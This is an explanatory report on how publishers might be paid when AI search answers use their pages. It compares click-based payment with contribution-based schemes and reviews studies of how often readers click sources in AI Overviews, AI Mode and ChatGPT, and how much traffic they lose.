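# Paying the Sources of AI Answers by the Click: Click-Through, Position Bias and Contribution

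## What is paid for when an AI answer uses a publisher's work?

In this report, an AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a query, using web pages that a search system has retrieved. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the summaries on many of its search results pages, and the replies of ChatGPT and the AI search company Perplexity when those products consult the web. The pages come from newspapers, magazines, forums and hobby sites, and each page, or its publisher, is a source. Several technology companies now pay some of their sources, but they have not settled on what to count in setting the payments. One option is click-based payment, in which a company divides a sum of money among sources in proportion to the clicks their links receive.

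### How a page becomes part of an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a crawler (a program that visits websites and copies their pages) brings pages into a search index. When a query arrives, a search engine picks relevant pages from the index, and software puts their text into the model's context window (the text that the model can draw on as it writes). The model then writes an answer with citations (visible links or labels that name a source) to some of those pages. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, describe this process as the conventional form of retrieval-augmented generation.

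Many retrieved pages never get a citation. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports research by the software firm AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. But a page can evidently shape an answer without being cited. Pachal also points to Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, whose study of 1.4 million prompts found that ChatGPT relies heavily on the forum site Reddit for background on a topic but rarely credits it.

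A click can only occur after all this, when the answer is on the screen. The reader may follow a citation inside the answer or, on a search results page, scroll past the answer to an ordinary link. The reader may also stop there. A search is called zero-click if the reader visits no outside website from the results page.

The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times that a link, or the page with the link on it, appeared. Suppose that 1,000 searches each bring up an AI Overview with five links, and that readers click those links ten times in all. The click-through rate is then 1% per search and 0.2% per link shown. Both figures are correct, but a rate per search should not be compared with a rate per link.

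Two more terms are easy to run together. Placement is where and how prominently a link appears: first or fifth, in the text of the answer or in a list beside it. Contribution is how much a source adds to the information in the answer, given the other sources available. Imagine an answer about a ferry strike that draws on six articles. All six give the date of the strike, so the answer would lose nothing on that point if any one of them vanished. Only the local paper lists the cancelled sailings. Its contribution is large even if its link comes last, and even if no reader opens it. (Economists have several ways to put a number on contribution, and the choice among them moves real money.)

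### The older exchange

Search engines used publishers' pages long before language models did, mostly without paying for them. Conroy writes in *Making AI search smarter* that for nearly 30 years, sites let search engines crawl their pages in return for visitors, whom they turned into income through advertising or subscriptions. Conroy writes for Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 20% of the web and which now sells tools for charging AI companies, so he has an interest in calling this arrangement broken. But Mobius and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, give much the same history, in which the intermediary showed a headline, the reader clicked through, and the publisher made money from the visit.

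In that arrangement, a click recorded that a reader wanted the page and also compensated the publisher, since the visit itself was worth something. Nobody had to work out how much of the search engine's value came from one article, because a reader who wanted what was in the article usually had to visit the page.

An AI answer gives users the information on the results page, so publishers' material is still crawled and used, but often without a visit to their sites. Conroy cites a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary only about 1% of the time, as do Mobius and colleagues. Conroy adds that a site that opts out of AI becomes hard to find. That is beginning to change, at least in Britain. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, the competition authority there has required Google to let publishers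 keep their content out of its generative search features without losing ordinary search visibility.

Google does not accept that the exchange has ended. In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a June 2026 statement, Erickson says that products like Search still show prominent links, including in AI features, and send billions of clicks to websites every day. That total includes clicks from ordinary search results, so it doesn't show how many come from AI answers.

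### What a payment can be tied to

The simplest form of payment is a flat licence, under which an AI company pays a publisher a fixed fee to use its material, without measuring how much is used. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Rijo (2026) in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, a summary of a guide from Prebid, an organisation best known for advertising-auction software. Such deals go mostly to the largest groups, and they may be becoming rarer. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who told a London meeting that talks with AI companies had almost stopped.

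A second option is to charge for the crawl. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* announced such a system in July 2025. The site owner sets a price, and an AI crawler must pay it for each page fetch. The minimum is $0.001, or $1,000 for a million fetches, before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. Rijo reports that publishers can check each charge against their own server logs, an advantage over schemes in which the buyer does the counting. But an AI company can pay for one fetch, store the page, and use the copy in thousands of answers. Pay Per Crawl was still in closed beta in November 2026, and Cloudflare had not named the crawlers that pay through it.

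Cloudflare now regards the crawl as a crude measure. In July 2026 it began turning Pay Per Crawl into a second product, Pay Per Use, which entered beta on 30 September. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. Publishers earn money only for the uses that AI companies report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). This count is closer to what publishers want to sell, but it replaces one they could verify.

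Buyers differ in what they count as a use. Ceramic.ai, one of the first two partners, pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results. You.com, the other, lets AI agents buy a particular piece of premium content when they need it. Ceramic's rule is about as close as any current scheme comes to paying for citation alone, and PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations* describes it that way in its headline. But under Ceramic's stated rule, a publisher would still be paid if an AI agent received its page in the search results, read it and left it out of the answer.

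The larger companies are now experimenting with paying for measured contribution. Drawing on industry sources and screenshots, Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google's "AI contribution pilot" pays publishers when their content contributes significantly to answers in Gemini (its chatbot), AI Overviews or AI Mode (the conversational version of its search). Google decides what counts as significant. Participants see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but not how Google calculated it. Google confirmed the pilot to Davies and Guaglione and called it an early-stage test.

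About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Abu-Fadel relays that several small and midsize publishers put their payments at roughly 0.1% of their advertising revenue. According to the same account, some smaller sites have earned less than $1,000 over several months, while one early participant is on pace for more than $1 million a year. Publishers tend to earn more when they cover subjects with a keen niche audience and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming. Google may be paying for material that other sources could not have supplied, but its formula is secret, so this is a guess. The pilot is small next to Google's existing arrangements for displaying news. Erickson says that Google pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in Search, including in its generative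 features.

Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set their own licensing terms, and AI developers license content for particular purposes. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* says that payment is based on "delivered value". Technology Record's *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use* says this depends on how AI products use the content and what value it adds to their responses. Neither description gives a formula, and Mobius and colleagues observed in October 2026 that the announcement leaves the mechanism open. They proposed one and tested it in a prototype, but their paper does not suggest that the marketplace has adopted it.

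ProRata, a smaller company, has been more specific. In *Where to next*, a 2025 company statement, Jansen says that ProRata's software works out which sources shaped an answer and by how much. ProRata keeps half the advertising revenue from its answer product and divides the other half among the publishers in those proportions. In late 2026, Mobius and colleagues still cite ProRata as a working example of fractional credit, but note that its software analyses the finished text, not the process that produced it.

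### Who actually pays for clicks

None of the schemes above counts clicks. Perplexity's Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription tied to the company's web browser, Comet, is the one prominent programme that does. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reported that Perplexity had set aside an initial $42.5 million, that publishers would receive 80% of the subscription revenue, and that each publisher's cut would depend on the traffic its content drives. Search Engine Journal lists three kinds of traffic that earn money: visits by people, citations in Perplexity's search answers, and actions by its AI agent, such as scanning a user's calendar and suggesting something to read. Digiday likewise describes a pool with three categories, only one of which is direct visits by people, so a publisher could earn money from Comet Plus without any human visits.

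So none of these companies pays for AI answers by clicks alone. Click-based payment still deserves attention, partly because Perplexity's formula includes visits and partly because most publishers are in no programme at all. Those publishers get only the visits that links in an AI answer bring, so what they gain from the answer depends entirely on clicks.

### Three aims that need different counts

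Much of the disagreement over meters is about what the money is for. One aim is to reward contribution by paying whoever supplied the information in the answer. Google says this is the aim of its pilot, and ProRata says the same of its revenue share.

Another approach is to compensate publishers for lost traffic. Perplexity's older Publisher Program seems to do this. Engadget's *Perplexity has cooked up a new way to pay publishers* describes it as sharing advertising revenue with publishers according to how much traffic Perplexity's summaries take from them. There may be little revenue left to share, since Perplexity shelved advertising in February 2026, according to *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026), a report from the investment-research firm Sacra.

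The remaining aim is to reward reader interest by paying the sources that people choose to open. Comet Plus does this directly when it pays for human visits.

These aims can point to different publishers for the same answer. In the ferry strike example, the local paper with the list of cancelled sailings has contributed a great deal. A national site with a dramatic photograph of the stranded queue may have contributed almost nothing and still attract most of the clicks. A timetable service that the search engine never retrieved has contributed nothing, but it may have lost more visits than the other two because travellers no longer need to look anything up. To compensate the timetable service, someone would have to estimate how many people would have visited it without the answer. Clicks are a poor guide to that number and may mislead, since an answer that completely replaces a visit produces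 no click.

The objection to click-based payment comes mainly from people who hold the first aim. Most readers of an AI answer never click on a source, so payment would depend on a small minority, who may well want something different from everyone else. Those who do click tend to favour whatever comes first or stands out most, and the company that designs the page decides what that is. A source would then earn partly for its placement. It could also lose money by being useful, because readers have no reason to open the link if its material settles their question within the answer. A source that left them curious would be paid instead.

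## How often do readers click the sources of an AI answer?

Much of the case against paying by the click now rests on the 1% click rate that Conroy and Mobius and colleagues cite. The figure comes from one month of browsing by 900 people and first appeared in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later described the method more fully.

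### What Pew measured

The 900 US adults had agreed to install software that recorded the address of every web page they visited. In March 2025 they made about 2.5 million page visits, including 91,121 to Google Search pages for 68,879 distinct queries. Pew had the addresses of the results pages but not their contents, so in April a scraping service reran every search and saved the links, the text of any AI Overview, and up to three of the sources it cited. About 18% of the searches (12,593) produced an Overview.

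For each visit to a results page, the researchers then looked at the next address in that person's history. They counted a click on the Overview if the address matched a saved citation, and a click on an ordinary result if it matched another link on the page.

People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an Overview (26% of visits, against 16%). Since 88% of Overviews cited three or more sources, the rate for a single cited link was probably about a third of 1% or lower. The 1% must also be based on few clicks, perhaps a couple of hundred at most, which is enough to show that such clicks are rare but not which kinds of source people prefer.

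The comparison between 8% and 15% is observational. Google decides which searches get an Overview, and it favours questions and long queries. In Pew's data, 53% of searches with ten or more words produced an Overview, against 8% of searches with one or two words. People who type long questions may click less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The difference remained, but they do not claim that Overviews caused it.

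The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison, but it does depend on matching panelists' clicks to Overviews that Pew saved later. An Overview can change from day to day, so the one Pew saved in April may have cited different pages from the one a panelist saw in March. Pew would then have missed clicks on sources that were no longer cited. It would also have missed most clicks on a fourth or fifth citation, although desktop users saw those only if they pressed "Show all". Both problems lower the figure. Pew also credited a click to the Overview when the link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, which raises it. It's hard to say what these errors add up to, but if Pew missed half of all citation clicks, the true rate would still be only 2%.

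Google rejected the study, telling MediaPost that Pew had used a "flawed methodology" and a skewed set of queries that did not represent Search traffic. It added that it had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. Pew's Aaron Smith replied that the findings broadly agreed with those of independent web analytics firms, according to a BBC News report quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*.

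The complaint about queries has some merit. Pew's panelists typed their own queries in ordinary use, but 900 people are a small sample of Google's users, and the mix of queries matters a lot. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A different set of queries could easily have changed how often Pew's panelists saw an Overview. But it would not have made citation clicks common unless it also greatly changed what people did once they saw one. Google gave no click rate of its own for citations in its statement.

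### One per cent of visits and 8% of clicks

A more recent figure looks much higher. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the searches of about 1,000 American desktop users in January and February 2026, in an experiment where a browser extension hid Overviews from some of them. In an article for the economics site ProMarket, they report that citations inside Overviews brought about 8% of all clicks. Sen told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the share was 7 or 8%, and that this was higher than Pew's figure.

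But Pew measured the share of visits in which readers clicked a citation, while Agarwal and Sen measured the share of clicks that went to citations. At Pew's rates, 1,000 visits to pages with an Overview would produce about 10 clicks on citations and 80 on ordinary results. Readers would then click a citation in about 1% of visits, but citations would receive about 11% of the clicks (10 of 90), close to the share that Agarwal and Sen found.

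The conversion can also go the other way. According to PPC Land, the June 2026 revision of the paper puts clicks to outside sites at 0.37 per search when an Overview appears. If the 8% refers to those searches, citations received about 3 clicks per 100 searches with an Overview. (The ProMarket article does not specify. If "all clicks" includes clicks from searches without an Overview, the figure is nearer 10 per 100.)

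So the two numbers are compatible, but in the same unit, Agarwal and Sen's is still about three times Pew's or more. Most of that gap seems to exist because Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked more on everything. Over a quarter of their searches with a visible Overview led to an outside website, whereas Pew's two rates add up to about 9% of visits. Agarwal and Sen logged clicks directly, on desktop computers only. Pew inferred clicks from web addresses and counted repeat visits to the same results page separately, which may have lowered its rates. Google has begun making the links in Overviews more prominent, and Agarwal told Seufert that the effect was not yet known.

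The rate per visit is the more important of the two for click-based payment, because it is the share of answers that would provide any evidence about whom to pay. On these figures, that share is between one in a hundred and, on the most generous reading, one in ten.

### ChatGPT

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) has the best outside evidence on ChatGPT. It uses browsing records from the US panel of Comscore, an audience-measurement firm. Between October 2024 and July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led the user to another website at least once. The rate per message was 1.3% in July 2025. For Google, the rate was 31.1% of queries, about double Pew's rate for results pages without an Overview, so the measured rate can depend as much on the panel and unit as on the product. The 1.3% is probably the fairer comparison with Google's 31.1%, because a Google query is more like a single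 message than a whole session.

Even that comparison understates ChatGPT's click rate a little, because many of its answers don't use the web and may have no sources to click. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* reports an analysis by Semrush, a search-marketing firm, in which ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024. If all the visits in the Comscore data came from answers that used a web search, the rate per answer with web sources would be roughly 3 or 4%. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of data from different months.

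OpenAI can see clicks that a panel would miss. Search Engine Journal's *Inside ChatGPT’s Confidential Report Visibility Metrics [Part 1]* describes a confidential report that OpenAI prepared for one large publisher and that a contributor to the site obtained. The publisher's most successful page appeared in 185,000 conversations in a month and received clicks in 3,800 of them, or 2%. But ChatGPT often showed the link more than once in a conversation. If each appearance is counted, the page had 518,000 impressions and 4,400 clicks that month, a rate of a little over 0.8%. Most of the publisher's other pages had rates typically around 0.1%, and many had no clicks.

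Click-through rates varied widely within ChatGPT's interface, which the averages don't show. Links in the main answer had rates between 0.01% and 1.6%, while citations at the foot of an answer reached 6 to 11%. But the main answer accounted for nearly all the impressions, so the higher rates had little effect on the total.

These numbers come from the company's own logs, so they should be the most reliable available, but they have been made public only second-hand and for a single publisher, and the two accounts of them differ. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reports 610,775 impressions and 4,238 clicks for a top page, a rate of 0.69%. The two accounts may describe different pages or periods, but both put the rate per impression below 1%.

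People click more in user studies. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chat assistants. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12%, and participants hovered over its references about 22% of the time. Volunteers in a study may well check sources more carefully than they would at home, so 12% is not a good estimate for everyday use. The researchers considered even this rate low, particularly as participants were mostly satisfied with answers they had not checked.

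Another experiment, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), tested several ways of showing sources on 394 people. The average number of clicks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 depending on the design. Most participants clicked nothing, and a minority who opened several sources raised the average.

The evidence above does not cover Perplexity. This matters because Perplexity's Comet Plus programme is the one that pays partly for visits. Click rates from ChatGPT or Google may not apply to Perplexity, because it displays its sources differently and because people who pay for a subscription that includes publishers' work may be more inclined to read it.

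### AI Mode

The figures for Google's AI Mode vary widely. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) reported on early users in a panel run by the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. Thrive Agency, a marketing company, cites a figure from Semrush's browsing data. Growth Memo, a newsletter about search, analysed 250 tasks from a usability study, and Search Engine Land published a study of 52 people who had to find a dentist, a dermatologist or a botox provider. Agarwal and Sen's experiment also included a group whose Google searches all went to AI Mode.

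| Measured by | What counts as one observation | Share with a click to an outside site |
|---|---|---|
| Sussman | A search | Under about 3% |
| Semrush, via Thrive Agency | A session | 6–8% |
| Growth Memo | A session on a set task | About 22% |
| Agarwal and Sen | A conversation, with all follow-up questions | 30% |
| Search Engine Land | A session spent choosing a local service | 69% |

The rates vary partly because of the unit of measurement. A session or conversation can include several questions, and it counts as having a click if the reader clicks at any point. The task probably matters more. Somebody choosing a dentist has good reason to look at the dentist's website, and only 27% of the people in that study felt ready to decide from the AI summary alone. Agarwal and Sen call their AI Mode results exploratory because many participants uninstalled the extension or found a way around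 it, so the 30% figure describes people who tolerated the change.

The two clickstream figures are the better guide to everyday use, because nobody told those users what to search for. But neither is strong evidence, since marketing companies produced both, and the data behind Sussman's figure cover only May to August 2025, when AI Mode was new.

### Shares of traffic are not click rates

Publishers mostly see these clicks as traffic to their own sites. Chatbots account for less than 1% of publishers' page views from referrals, according to Chartbeat data reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). This is a share of all referred traffic, including traffic from Google, not a click-through rate like Pew's 1%. The share would rise if Google sent fewer readers, even if chatbot users clicked no more often. Page views from Google Search did fall by 34%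 between December 2024 and December 2025, while those from ChatGPT more than tripled, but neither change shows how likely a ChatGPT user is to open a source.

Real click-through rates can also mislead when the number of impressions changes. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, was alarmed to find that the click-through rate for brands cited in AI Overviews had fallen steadily from March 2025. The brands' clicks had stayed flat while their impressions more than doubled. Under a fixed price per click, those brands would have earned the same as before, although Google was showing them far more often.

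Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from about 60% in 2024. SparkToro, the firm behind the research, counted visits to Google's own services, such as Maps, as clicks, so the share of searches that sent nobody to an outside website must be higher.

### Wikipedia's references

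Readers rarely clicked references even before AI answers existed. A Wikipedia article is also a summary with links to its sources. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English edition, excluding editors and bots, used those links over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views overall, 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices.

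Compared with Wikipedia's rate, 1% for AI Overviews isn't especially low. The comparison is loose, though, because Wikipedia keeps its full references at the foot of the page and many of its readers want only a quick fact. Wikipedia's rate also depends on how it is averaged. If every article counts equally, however few people read it, the desktop rate is 1.1%, almost twice the rate for all page views.

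Short articles had a click rate of 0.68%, against 0.27% for long ones. Rates also fell when the same article grew substantially between autumn 2018 and spring 2019, which suggests that people turn to the references when the article lacks what they want. AI tools do not always follow this pattern. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found an average click-through rate of 5.5% for reports that a language model judged high quality, compared with 3.8% for weaker ones. Those users were looking for scientific literature, so following a link was often part of their task.

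A tiny click rate can still produce many clicks. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports more than 14 million reference clicks in one month. But Piccardi and colleagues found that 93% of the 24 million distinct web addresses cited on English Wikipedia received no clicks in four weeks, so payment by the click would have given those pages nothing for that period.

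Small sources in AI answers would face a similar problem. Suppose a local newspaper's page is cited in 50 AI Overviews in a month, and each appearance has a one-in-300 chance of a click, in line with Pew's figures. The page then has about an 85% chance of receiving no clicks that month. If it received none and a rival page with the same chances got one by luck, only the rival would be paid.

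## Do AI answers cause the loss of clicks?

Low click rates do not prove that AI answers keep readers from clicking, because some searches would have ended on the results page anyway. Someone who wants to know how many ounces are in a pint needs only a number, while someone who types the name of a bank probably wants the bank's website. If Google puts Overviews mainly on searches like the first, results pages with an Overview will get fewer clicks even if nobody reads the Overview.

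Pew compared pages with and without an Overview. Its regression adjusted for the length and form of each query but could not adjust for what the person wanted, which weakens the comparison.

Comparisons over time have a different problem, because other things changed besides Overviews. PPC Land lists several such comparisons. Ahrefs put the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and at 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive found that click-through rates on searches with Overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, but rates for paid ads on the same searches fell by 68%. When Agarwal and Sen later hid Overviews from some users, ad clicks did not change detectably. Something besides Overviews therefore probably lowered the rates Seer measured.

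### Hiding the Overview at random

Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned who saw Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study. The researchers excluded 19 people whose work involved rating Google's search quality, since they were unlikely to search like ordinary users.

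Participants installed a Chrome extension on a desktop computer and browsed as usual for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension only recorded what they did. For 374 others, it removed every AI Overview and moved the search results up to fill the gap. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure whether they had.

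The extension could detect when Google had returned an Overview, even if it then hid the Overview from the user. Agarwal and Sen could therefore limit the comparison to searches that returned an Overview, which was visible to one group and hidden from the other. About 41% of searches returned one.

| Searches that brought up an Overview | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic (unpaid) clicks to outside sites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
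| Share of zero-click searches | 0.73 | 0.54 |

So the Overview reduced clicks by 39.8%. These figures come from the June 2026 revision of the paper, as PPC Land reports it. The April draft, which used a slightly different set of searches, gives 38%.

Searches without an Overview served as a check, because the extension had nothing to hide on them. In the April draft, people made 0.63 clicks per search of this kind in the group that could see Overviews and 0.66 in the group whose Overviews were hidden, a difference small enough to be chance. If the groups had differed in some other way, or if the extension itself had affected clicking, the gap should have appeared on these searches too.

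In the same draft's sample, a simple comparison of searches with and without an Overview would have been about right. People who saw Google's normal pages made 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.63 without one, a gap of 0.25, which is close to the experiment's estimate of 0.24 for the effect of the Overview. The two figures are close because the searches that attract Overviews led to nearly as many clicks as other searches once the Overview was removed (0.61 against 0.66). This was hard to know without the experiment, and it may not hold for other samples, such as Pew's.

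Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the results page, including the Overview's citations. The 0.37 therefore already accounts for readers the Overview sent to its sources. If about 3 clicks per 100 searches went to citations, the other links on the page lost about 28.

The 40% loss applies only to searches with an Overview. Across all searches in the April draft, clicks fell about 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search. This overall loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often, as it has been doing. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a Similarweb estimate that Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

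The loss of clicks varied by type of search and by searcher. Informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, gained 0.26 clicks each when the extension hid the Overview. Searches for a particular website, or by people ready to buy something, showed no clear change, but there were too few to rule one out. Hiding Overviews added about 0.18 clicks per search among younger participants and 0.32 among those above the median age of 37. It also had a larger effect on people comfortable with AI tools. A publisher of reference articles for older readers could therefore lose many more clicks than average.

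Agarwal and Sen also looked at whether Overviews benefited users. They asked participants to rate Google at the end of the two weeks, and about 90% of those who had stayed active replied. Average ratings for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it were all around 4 out of 5, whether or not people had seen Overviews. The researchers conclude that Overviews did not measurably improve the experience. But this is a fairly crude test, because saving ten seconds on a search is useful and yet might not change how someone rates two weeks of Googling.

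### At the top of the page or lower down

Nearly all of the lost clicks came from searches where the Overview appeared above every ordinary result, as it did more than 80% of the time. In the April draft, hiding the Overview in these searches raised clicks by 88%, from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the Overview appeared lower on the page, hiding it made no difference (0.68 clicks against 0.69).

Agarwal and Sen warn against concluding from this result that Google could save publishers' traffic by moving Overviews down the page. They randomised whether people saw an Overview, but Google chose where to put it. Google may place an Overview lower when it expects people to want a particular website, and those people would click through wherever the Overview stood. The searches did differ a little in this direction. With Overviews hidden, searches that would have had one lower down produced 0.69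 clicks, against 0.60 for those that would have had one at the top. Measuring the effect of position itself would require moving the same Overview up and down the page at random.

### AI Mode and a second experiment

Participants whom the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for those who saw Google's usual pages. The real difference may be larger, because each AI Mode conversation counted as one search. The AI Mode group's satisfaction was also more than a point lower on the five-point scale. These results are only exploratory because so many people dropped out, and those who did probably liked AI Mode even less than those who stayed.

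*AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa, August 2026) reports a separate, preregistered experiment with 1,100 people using Google in everyday browsing. Some saw Google without Overviews or AI Mode, and others could use only AI Mode. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, reports that removing the AI features raised the click-through rate to outside sites by 8.8 percentage points, while limiting people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points.

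The 8.8 points are close to what Agarwal and Sen found. In their April draft, hiding Overviews raised the share of all searches with an outside click from 40% to 50%. Liu reports that in both experiments, Overviews reduced clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. This agreement between two teams with separate participants is the best reason to believe that Overviews cause a large loss of clicks.

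The studies agree less about how much AI Mode reduces clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the share of searches with a click falls by 10 percentage points, about half the drop that Wang and colleagues found. Counting a conversation as one search could explain some of the gap, and so could people who disliked AI Mode dropping out.

Both teams found that AI Mode lowered satisfaction. Wang and colleagues also found that it reduced trust in the information people found on Google, while Agarwal and Sen asked about trust in AI-generated information in general and found no change. These results need not conflict, because the questions were different. Lazuk reports that use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points among Wang and colleagues' AI Mode users, evidently because some were unhappy enough to search elsewhere. People who choose AI Mode for themselves may behave differently.

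### A smaller loss for Wikipedia

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated how Google's public launch of Overviews affected traffic to Wikipedia. Experiments on a thousand people can't show the effect on a particular website. Google made Overviews a standard part of US search in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers therefore compared visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages, from December 2023 to December 2024.

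The averages for the 499,927 articles in the German comparison illustrate this method, known as difference-in-differences. Monthly search visits to the English versions fell from 4,222 per article before May to 3,559 afterwards, a drop of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions, which were not exposed to Overviews, fell by 10.8% over the same period. If English traffic would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion as German traffic, Overviews reduced it by only about 5.45%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put their effect at almost three times that.

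With French as the comparison, the estimate is 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

These estimates are far below 40%, but they cover all search visits to English Wikipedia. Most of its readers were outside the United States, and many American searches had no Overview. If 40% of the visits came from Americans, 30% of their searches would have shown an Overview, and those searches lost 40% of their clicks, Wikipedia would lose 4.8% of its search visits, almost exactly what the study found. The 30% is an assumption. With 18%, a figure that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite from later audits, the loss would be about 3%. In either case, the Wikipedia result does not contradict the experiments.

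Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's result is less certain, however, because English and German search traffic might have drifted apart in 2024 for reasons unrelated to Overviews. The result withstands unrelated drift of up to 40% of the largest change between the two languages before May (35% for French), which isn't a wide margin. When they used Japanese as the comparison instead, over a shorter period, the estimated loss was 16.5%, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Google disputes the study's measure of search referrals, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

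### More comments on Reddit

Reddit seems to have gained from Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) makes use of Google's rule against sexually explicit material in its AI search features. Ordinary Reddit communities can appear in Overviews, but those that Reddit labels "not safe for work" can appear only in Google's normal search results. The paper follows 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compares the two groups before and after 15 August 2024, when Google extended Overviews to six more countries, including Britain and India.

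Daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to those in adult communities, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%. The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities where people mostly share opinions, advice and experiences as in communities devoted to facts. Zhang and colleagues think that a summary can replace a factual page but makes people curious about a discussion. Someone who asks for the capital of France needs only the answer, but someone who wonders what it's like to live in Paris may want to read what residents say.

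The study measured comments, but most people who read a Reddit thread never comment on it, so visits could have fallen while comments rose. The comparison is also valid only if nothing else favoured ordinary communities over adult ones, which is hard to guarantee over a year.

Still, the result plausibly fits with the others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Reddit rarely ranks near the top of the ordinary results but is among the sources Overviews cite most. Reddit therefore had fewer clicks to lose than Wikipedia and could gain more from a citation.

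After Google launched AI Mode, the extra gain for opinion and advice communities disappeared for comments and fell by 59% for the number of people commenting. Readers could now ask Google their follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues tested other explanations, such as growing trust in AI answers, and found that these did not account for most of the change. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode reduced clicks to Reddit, which fits with readers asking Google instead.

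### Searches that no longer happen

All of these studies concern Google's AI features. ChatGPT could also reduce visits to publishers by replacing the Google search that would have produced the click. The Comscore records in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* provide some evidence on this.

In the sample, 1,008 households began using ChatGPT regularly. They searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo for the first few weeks, but after 20 to 30 weeks their searches had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that had not yet started. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the fall. People may take up ChatGPT when their needs change, for example because they are looking for a job, and such a change would affect their searches anyway.

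They found a cleaner test in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, because households did not choose that date. Compared with users of Google's Gemini, households that gained web search used ChatGPT more but did not reduce their conventional searches by a detectable amount overall. Searches fell by 3.7 a week, or about 36%, among households that had previously searched relatively little. For households that had searched a lot, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

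The evidence that ChatGPT replaces searches is mixed and much weaker than the evidence on Overviews. When ChatGPT does replace a search, the publisher's click-through rate on Google will not reflect the loss, because a search that never took place is not in the denominator.

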